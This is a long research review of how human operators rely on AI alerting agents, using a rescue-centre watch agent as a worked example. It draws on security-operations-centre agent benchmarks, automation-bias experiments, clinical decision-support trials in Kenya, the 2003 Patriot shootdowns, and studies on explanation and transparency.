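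Where lives are at stake, it seems reasonable to accept several false alarms for each miss, as long as a fair share of the alerts are real. A ratio of four false alarms to one miss is not a safe target by itself. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, if an agent missed one of ten real contradictions and raised four false alarms, about 70 per cent of its alerts would be real, but the agent in the example is not nearly sensitive enough to achieve that.

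### Graded alerts and good aids that people use badly

A graded or likelihood alarm shows how certain a warning is, for example with amber for a possible conflict and red for a definite one. This could let the officer drop everything for red but finish a phone call before looking at amber, though the evidence that graded alarms help is mixed. Robert Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that a four-level alarm helped people when their other task was hard, but the study had only six participants. Wickens and Colcombe tested a middle level of warning and found no general benefit. Pilots responded more slowly to the graded alerts when tracking was difficult, and in the first experiment the graded alerts also made their tracking worse.

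People may make little use of a number that shows how strong an aid's evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked students to judge whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. A computer aid gave its answer first, and the students knew that it was right 93 per cent of the time. In two experiments the aid also gave a number showing the strength of its evidence, and in one it gave only the colour. Sensitivity rose by 0.48 in the first of the two experiments with the number and by 0.55 in the experiment without it.

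The students also used the aid badly in general. With it they were right about 90 per cent of the time, less often than if they had always copied its answer. The best combination of their judgments and the aid's would have beaten the aid alone, but the students fell short of that ideal by about one unit of $d'$ in all three experiments. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a short report of similar work, found that pairs of people combined their judgments more efficiently than people did with a machine.

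Classifying dots is very different from running a rescue, and an officer, unlike the students, can ask what an alert is based on. Still, a designer shouldn't expect the combined sensitivity of the agent and the officer to equal the sum of the two. Averages can also hide very different habits. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, by Schuler and Yang, 41 people worked with alarms that were right 70 per cent of the time. By the last quarter of the session, 16 people followed nearly every alarm without checking, up from 4 at the start, while 15 almost never did so.

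Graded confidence has a further problem in a watch agent, because the model's stated confidence was nearly always high in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Levels based on it would put almost everything in red, however they were worded. Levels based on how soon the officer must act are more promising, because software can calculate that time from positions and speeds.

### The largest live test: security operations centres

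Security operations centres have dealt with alert fatigue for years, on a larger scale than rescue centres face. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the state in which too many alerts are false, analysts leave too many undecided, or their accuracy falls too far during a shift. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert or by looking only at those with a high severity score, and attackers can exploit both habits. According to a field measurement cited in the paper, only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts in one large centre were linked to a true attack.

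Language-model agents can investigate such alerts before an analyst sees them, whereas analysts have mostly used chat assistants to help them understand alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to test how well agents investigate alerts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through working monitoring software. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records with a fixed set of tools, and then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. The test set had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

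Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent, all built on GPT-4.1. The simplest made a few searches and decided in one pass. Others searched step by step, took a majority vote of three investigations, reviewed their own decision, or wrote themselves questions to check their work. The researchers then designed a sixth, AIDA, to fix the failures they had found.

| Approach | Attacks missed | Tokens (units of text) per alert |
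|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Majority of three investigations | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Checking its own answer with questions | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 33,942 |

The two approaches not shown in the table also missed more than 40 per cent. More computing did not improve the results, and the majority vote did worse than a single pass, as one would expect if three runs of the same model share their errors.

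Three behaviours explain many of the missed attacks. First, the agents took an empty search result to mean there was no attack. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6 per cent of attacks when its searches returned nothing and 30.3 per cent when they returned something. Second, self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions and reversed 79 right ones, and the agent with the checking questions corrected 25 and reversed 132. Third, the agents searched no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody looks at a dismissed alert again.

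In AIDA, an agent commits to a decision, and a challenger that sees the evidence but not the agent's reasoning argues against it. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a reasonably complete search. It escalated 18.4 per cent of the alerts and took 12.7 seconds per alert. The judge overturned 31 decisions, all of them wrong escalations of harmless alerts, although the same model played every role. So a second model call can help when it has a different job and does not start from the first call's reasoning.

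Much of the improvement came from how the investigating agent gathered and recorded evidence, not from the reviewers. On a sample of 300 alerts, that agent alone caught 92.6 per cent of attacks, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The reviewers mainly cut false alarms, from five to one, though in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance.

The benchmark also has a serious weakness, because it covers very few kinds of attack. Two detection rules, both for failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed seven and raised twelve. Nobody could have known to choose those rules without the answers. AIDA did nearly as well on a different recording, where it caught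 19 of 20 attacks, but that recording came from the same family of data.

The share of escalations that are correct also depends on how common real attacks are. Attacks made up 18 per cent of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, and 95 per cent of AIDA's escalations were correct. If AIDA's error rates stayed the same in a centre where one alert in 10,000 was real, fewer than 1 per cent of its escalations would be correct. It would still be useful, because analysts would face about 118 alerts instead of 10,000.

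Another way to set the threshold is to forbid misses and then remove as many false alarms as possible. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) did this with alerts from a real company. The system rewrites an agent's instructions until the agent catches every threat in a set of 100 past alerts, then picks the most accurate of the versions that pass. On later alerts, the agent still caught every threat in three of four scenarios, but in the other it missed about 19 per cent. One of the tuning sets contained only eight threats. An agent that misses three threats in ten would catch all eight about 6 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on a set that small does not rule out a high miss rate. Chen and colleagues therefore also have people check samples of the alerts that the agent closes.

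### Choosing the moment

Alerts differ in how long they can wait. A useful measure is slack, which is the time until harm minus the time help needs to arrive and the time the officer needs to check and decide. If the drifting boat is two hours from the rocks, the lifeboat needs 50 minutes and the officer needs ten, the slack is an hour. Two ferries that will collide in six minutes may have no slack.

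Waiting spares the officer, and predictions also improve as an event approaches. The agent can use part of the hour to see whether the boat's speed changes or the skipper calls, and many false alerts will disappear by themselves. However, the alert must pass the freshness check again before it appears, and waiting uses up time the officer might have wanted, so the agent should not wait the whole hour to become certain.

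Sound is the most effective way to interrupt, but it can disrupt an operator's other work more as alerts become more frequent. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots detected conflicts better with spoken warnings than with coloured ones and tracked equally well with both. In the second, which had more alerts, they responded slightly faster to speech but seemed to track slightly worse, though both differences were only marginally significant. Even so, a rescue centre has good reason to keep sound for the few alerts that cannot wait, especially as the officer may be listening to a weak radio call.

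### A tiered policy for the rescue centre

The policy below sorts alerts by danger and slack. The limit of 15 minutes is a starting point for testing.

| Tier | When it applies | What the agent needs first | What the officer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | Somebody may be in danger and slack is under 15 minutes | One credible source | A sound and a marked symbol at once |
| Next pause | Somebody may be in danger and slack is longer | A check against a different source, or a note that none was available | A silent message, which becomes an interruption when slack falls to 15 minutes |
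| Hourly list | Sources conflict, but nobody appears to be in danger | A failed comparison with both items and their times | An entry in a list to open when convenient |
| Log only | A difference of time, units or definition explains the conflict | Positive evidence for that explanation | Nothing, apart from a few entries to check at handover |

Sorting by danger saves attention and also raises the base rate. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 comparisons concern people in immediate danger, and two of those involve a real contradiction. The base rate in this group is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, so the original threshold gives a predictive value of about 48 per cent instead of 8. The centre can then lower the threshold for this group. At the same sensitivity, a hit rate of 0.95 means about five false interruptions a watch and a predictive value of 28 per cent. That may be acceptable for a tier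 meant to save lives, and the hourly list can have a much stricter threshold.

Li and Hai's results give some support for setting the threshold according to the losses each kind of error causes. Choosing the number of votes needed in this way reduced expected losses by 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for shared errors reduced them by only another 3 per cent.

An empty search should never move an item down to the log. If the radar cannot reach a position, the item stays at its current level, with a note that the check was not possible. Requiring more evidence to close an item than to raise one will increase the number of alerts, so the centre must allow for this when it sets the thresholds.

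Under this policy, the agent sends a silent message about the drifting boat at 02:16, and the officer reads it after the phone call at 02:21. If nobody responds, the agent interrupts the officer when the slack falls to 15 minutes. The agent puts the cargo ship with two positions on the hourly list, and moves it straight to the top tier if the ship sends a distress call.

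## How often operators follow wrong advice or miss what the agent missed

At 02:21 the watch officer reads a message from the agent that a fishing boat may be adrift. The message may be wrong, and the agent may also have missed a second boat in trouble. An officer working without an agent would get some of these cases right, but people with a good aid tend to check less.

### Two errors and a habit

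Automation bias means letting an automated aid's output replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students doing a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

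Many of these errors come from complacency, in which an operator checks the raw information less often than the situation requires because the automation seems to be working well. This can last for months without harm, as long as the automation works.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once and shift their attention from the automated task to the others. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less necessary checking seems. Automation bias can also occur in people who do check, because some of them look at the reading that contradicts the advice and fail to take it in. They found these effects in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent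 automation bias.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator who divides their attention among many instruments as well as possible will still miss some failures, so researchers would have to show that the operator looked less often than the best schedule requires. The objection is a good one, because a lone officer who re-checked every silent hour of forty boats while the phone rang would be doing the job badly. Counting the errors that reach a decision is therefore more useful than counting how often people look.

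### The first failure after a run of good advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two errors directly. People diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that was right for several trials in a row and then failed without warning, giving some people no diagnosis and the rest a wrong one.

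People diagnosed faults faster, more accurately, and with less effort when the aid was right, but they lost all three advantages when it failed. People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm the first time, whereas false alarms do harm gradually, because a diagnosis tells people what they would find if they looked. A watch agent gives both alerts and diagnoses. The experiment probably understates the danger of the agent's omissions, because people already looking for a fault notice when their aid offers no diagnosis, but an officer on a quiet night has no reason to notice that an alert is missing.

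In a study in Psychological Science, 24 people each made 2,400 judgments about whether two aircraft would pass too close. They made some alone and some with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Right advice improved their accuracy, while wrong advice made them slower and less accurate. The study's model suggests that advice holds back the opposite answer, so that people still need some evidence of their own before they decide. If so, they are not simply copying the aid, and clear contrary evidence can still outweigh its advice.

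### Experiments with working professionals

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy*, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 per cent and the other about 85, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had good advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice the average. An aid that is wrong half the time is unrealistic, which could make the measured effect either larger than it would be in practice, because there are more errors to follow, or smaller, because people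 have more chances to become suspicious.

Showing explanations alongside advice may not protect people from following wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations were added.

Pathologists followed wrong advice less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 28 pathologists estimated what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with a computer's estimate beside them. The estimates came from a cell detector, not a language model, and the detector did badly on about half of the images. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that a common genetic test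 needs.

In 38 of the 560 aided judgments, about 7 per cent, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. In 29, they corrected a wrong answer after receiving right advice. By this measure the aid did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' average error in estimating the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had no time limit. The experts did not repeat their estimates without the aid, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

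The seven per cent figure is a share of all judgments, not the chance that an expert follows wrong advice, so it depends on how often the aid was wrong as well as on how people reacted. This explains much of the gap between it and the 0.2 per cent in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In that trial, pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a computer's help. The help corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, and in only 12 cases a pathologist gave up a right answer for the computer's wrong one. To measure how well its officers resist bad advice, a centre has to count only the cases where the advice was bad.

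Half of the images in Rosbach's experiment came with a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points) than without it (19 points). Experts also moved further towards the advice in general when they were short of time, and those with more years of experience moved less.

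Earlier findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended on automation more when rushed and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. They suggest that the effect varies with the task. They also point out that pathologists are usually rushed by the number of cases, not by a time limit on each one. The same is true of an officer with three calls waiting.

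In the largest recent experiment, 2,784 members of the public reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task (Jacob Beck and colleagues, cited in Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). People who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong let more wrong suggestions through. Those who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it, and paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. The result about effort applies directly to a watch officer, who will accept more wrong messages if rejecting one means filling in a form and accepting it takes one click.

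Professionals who choose when to consult a model may avoid some of these problems. Ronal Singh, Shahroz Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in security operations centres put to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts averaged only about seven queries a month each, in exchanges of one to three turns. They mostly asked the model to explain commands and other technical traces or to improve their writing, and they decided for themselves whether an event was an attack. The logs record what the analysts asked, but not whether the answers were right or what the analysts did with them, so the study gives no rate of automation bias. Ndichu and colleagues place it in a lower grade of field evidence than peer-reviewed trials. A chat assistant also waits for a question, whereas a watch agent sends its conclusions unasked.

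### A background assistant in Nairobi clinics

The closest field test of something like a watch agent took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, who train for three years and treat most conditions without a doctor. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read visit notes and comment on them. In 2024 clinicians had to press a button to get a comment. Since 2025 the software has checked the notes whenever the clinician finishes a section. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, which appears as a pop-up, but they still make the decision.

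In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the button. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 in part, so 58 per cent had some effect on the final notes, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm. Useful advice had an effect less often. Where the clinician's own notes contained a risk, the assistant's comments reduced it in 118 visits and left it in 548. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the assistant may not have commented on every risk, but they suggest that clinicians were not good at telling its bad advice from its good advice.

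*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the background version over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Half of the clinicians had the assistant, and for the others it ran silently so that the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Independent doctors who did not know which group a visit came from found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

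Seeing the alerts changed little in the first weeks, when 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Some clinicians were writing up visits after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so even correct advice came too late. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who had the assistant and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at all also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts.

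A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, this time without coaching or incentives.

| | On request, 2024 | In the background, early 2025 | Randomised trial, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,469 visits reviewed | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Unsafe advice | 7.8% of responses | No case of direct harm found in safety reports | 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts reviewed |
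| What clinicians did | Left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits | Left half as many red alerts unresolved after coaching | Followed 19.5% of red alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all |
| Effect | Risk reduced in 118 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference in treatment failure |

Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but perhaps not a smaller benefit.

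Reviewers judged 716 of the clinicians' responses to 1,000 red alerts to be unjustified. Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained unsafe advice, so at least 674 of the unjustified responses were to advice that was neutral or sound. The usual failure in this trial was doing too little with good advice. Laboratory experiments that plant errors in the advice can't reveal this failure, because they test whether people follow bad advice.

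The Penda studies provide less evidence on omissions. The independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5 per cent of visits where the assistant's last comment on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6 per cent of visits where its last comment on treatment was green. Doctors agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so these figures are rough, but a green mark clearly did not rule out an error. The first version showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green mark. Nobody measured whether the mark made clinicians check less.

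### When the pair does worse than the agent

Appropriate reliance means following an aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose the agent is right with probability $p$, the officer accepts a share $a$ of its right advice and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong advice. If every rejected error leads to the right decision, the two together are right with probability

$$P = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

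Suppose an agent is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the officer accepts 95 per cent of its right advice and rejects 40 per cent of its wrong advice. The officer then wrongly overrides the agent in 45 cases and catches 40 of its 100 errors. Together they are right in 895 cases, slightly fewer than the agent alone.

The officer improves on the agent only if the errors caught outnumber the right answers thrown away:

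$$(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-a)$$

If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice for most of the rejected advice to be wrong. If the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, the officer must be more than 49 times as likely.

| Agent right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 40% | 78.5% |
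| 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 40% | 93.1% |
| 98% | 95% | 40% | 93.9% |
| 98% | 95% | 100% | 95.1% |

An officer who rejects one in twenty right answers will be less accurate than the agent that is right 98 per cent of the time, even if the officer catches every error it makes. The fourth row shows that overriding the agent less often but with better reason helps more than being suspicious of all its advice.

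Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did considerably better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did worse than the better of the two when that was the AI, and did better when it was the people. It also did worse in tasks that involved choosing between options, which is much of what a watch officer does. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so there are now more tasks where AI alone beats people alone and the combination does worse than the AI.

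In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave doctors either GPT-4 or their usual reference material. The doctors with GPT-4 did not score significantly better, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with the reference material. *AI Consilium* reports two later randomised trials, one on managing patients and one from 2026 on diagnosis, in which doctors improved with the model but did not reliably beat the model alone.

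The formula counts all errors equally, but which errors are worse depends on the task. This is one reason for a rescue centre not to let the agent decide, even where the formula supports doing so. When the agent proposes a launch, stopping 40 needless launches may be worth delaying 45 good ones by a few minutes, as long as the officer soon reconsiders. When it reports people in danger, the 45 rejected messages may be 45 real emergencies, and the officer should have to produce some evidence before closing a report.

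Another reason is that in most of these experiments the person and the machine worked from the same written case, so the person had little to add. An officer, by contrast, hears the fear in a caller's voice and may know that a certain skipper always forgets to call back. Officers' rejections of the agent's advice are most valuable when they are based on information the agent could not read.

The agent's accuracy is also an average over familiar conditions. It might fall to 70 per cent in an unusual storm or after the loss of a feed, and the same officer then adds more than eight points, as the first row of the table shows. Somebody also has to be accountable for the decision whether to launch.

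This evidence supports involving officers in decisions where they have useful information of their own and enough practice to use it. It doesn't justify having them merely approve the agent's advice. For merging duplicate tracks, where officers have no information beyond the radar data, review may well make the results worse.

### Trusting the agent too little

Operators can also err by ignoring an aid that deserves attention. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Seeing the algorithm's mistakes apparently lowered their trust more than seeing its successes raised it.

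Mistakes that a person would never make seem especially damaging to trust. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that people lost more trust in an aid when it failed on tasks they found easy. Language models make such mistakes. In one of the Kenyan visits, AI Consult expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Clinicians in an earlier study said that advice to prescribe a drug they could not obtain also lowered their confidence in the tool. An officer who sees the agent misread "in port" may start to doubt its estimate of a boat's drift, even though ordinary software calculates the drift and handles the phrase correctly.

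People are sometimes right to be sceptical of a model's advice. Physicians interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) described a model that suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart might not have tolerated it. They were generally wary of conclusions presented without visible evidence. That is reasonable for a single piece of advice, but it also leads people to reject sound advice when the system doesn't show its evidence.

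Asking operators whether they trust the agent will not reveal whether they rely on it too much or too little. According to slides published by the National Academies, trust, which is an attitude, is often only weakly linked to dependence, which is behaviour. For example, all 36 clinicians at the Penda clinics who answered a survey about the background assistant said that it improved their care, yet clinicians with the assistant still left a red alert unresolved in a fifth of their visits. To find out how operators rely on the agent, a centre has to record what its officers do with right and wrong messages.

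### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports the inquiry into a Patriot crew's firing on a descending Tornado that their system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew believed they were under attack and had about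 a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system, with more emphasis on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

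Automation bias does not fully explain this error, because the crew did check the advice. They had time for only one check, and the lack of an answer fit the wrong classification, since a missile would not have answered either. Without the wider picture or more time, they had almost no way to tell whether the advice was right. Aboard the Vincennes, the crew made the opposite mistake by believing their own false reports over the ship's computers.

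The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that training encouraged crews to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with the new software, displays and training this would require.

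More control would have done little to protect the Tornado if the crew had still had only a minute and a single check. The officer who reads about the drifting boat at 02:21 is much better placed, because the lifeboat doesn't have to leave for most of an hour and the officer can call the skipper by radio.

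## Presenting findings so that operators can check them

The officer who reads about the drifting boat at 02:21 has time to check the message. The check takes seconds if the message shows the relevant radio log entries, the boat's speed and the wind, each with its time, but if it gives only a conclusion, the officer has to look all of these up.

Under the earlier rule, if a check takes one minute, alerts are worth checking when they are right between about 2 and 95 per cent of the time. If it takes five minutes and the costs are the same, that range narrows to between 8 and 75 per cent. An officer with a slow display would therefore be sensible to act without checking on alerts that are right 90 per cent of the time, including the 10 per cent that are wrong.

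An explanation helps when it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. If it only makes the answer sound more plausible, people may accept more answers without getting better at telling which are right.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the suggested route highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

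On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people with the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because following a line to look for a crossed wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but took more effort to follow, and people who got them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also helped, although payment had no consistent effect in the larger data-labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues.

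A proposed route through a maze is easy to check because the picture shows everything needed to expose a false one. But a watch agent's explanation can leave out the fact that would show it to be wrong. If the model misread a log entry, for instance, its paraphrase will contain the same mistake, so the message should quote the original entry.

### Explanations that persuade

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of helping people check an AI's answers. The 162 participants judged 15 answers about news articles on wildlife conservation, and about 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant passages, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

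| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

People with the explanation were fastest, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since anyone who accepted every answer would have been right 70 per cent of the time.

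The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants expected a second AI to check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer. An honest second opinion would probably do less harm, but the set-up resembles a watch agent that has to explain its own conclusion. People shown the passages also made mistakes, rejecting roughly one correct answer in six. For answers that summarised a lot of text, people judged more accurately with the full article than with the model's explanation.

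Sometimes people can't check an answer at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates a model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
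|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, but their figures support this less strongly than the paper suggests. Showing the reasoning or the argument in favour raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. The drop was about six percentage points, which could be chance because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements. Including the case against a conclusion still seems a sensible precaution, since it adds only a line of text.

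A watch agent's message should contain the two or three readings that matter, because a link to them is a weak substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that links and explanations can reduce overtrust in search assistants, although few people open the sources.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known account of what to show an operator is the US Army Research Laboratory's *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It defines transparency as how well a display lets the operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. The three levels of its model correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection.

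| Level | Question | Answer for the drifting boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the agent doing, and what is it trying to achieve? | Following a boat with reported engine trouble, in case it drifts ashore |
| 2 | Why? | The boat is making 1.5 knots, the wind is onshore and the skipper's call is overdue |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how uncertain is that? | The boat reaches the rocks in two hours if the engine stays off, but a boat that was fishing could move the same way |

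The evidence for the model is mixed. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators' performance consistently improved in their simulations as agents became more transparent. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found a more limited benefit in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). In their experiment, 193 people each carried out 120 missions in which an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. Everybody saw the aid's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards, such as thunderstorms, the aid had counted and how much each changed the score, so a missing symbol meant that the aid had overlooked a hazard.

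People made better use of correct recommendations with the fuller display. They accepted the plan and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94 per cent of these cases, compared with 88 per cent with the basic display. They decided in 13.5 seconds instead of 18 and rated their workload slightly lower. But they were no better at rejecting wrong plans. When the aid was right 90 per cent of the time, they rejected 65 per cent of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the basic one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the extra information when the aid was usually right.

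The extra display in the air traffic control experiment did help people when the advice was bad, perhaps because it showed the heights of the aircraft, whereas Gegoff's display showed how the aid had reached its score. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the maze result. People catch errors when they can see enough of the situation to notice that the advice doesn't match it.

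van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Nine measured situation awareness, and these found either an improvement or no effect. The method mattered, since one experiment found a benefit when it tested what people knew and none when people rated their own awareness. Only two studies found that transparency increased workload, one of them apparently because people had more text to read. Performance mostly improved when people were responding to an agent's proposals. However, twelve of the studies used students or other non-specialists.

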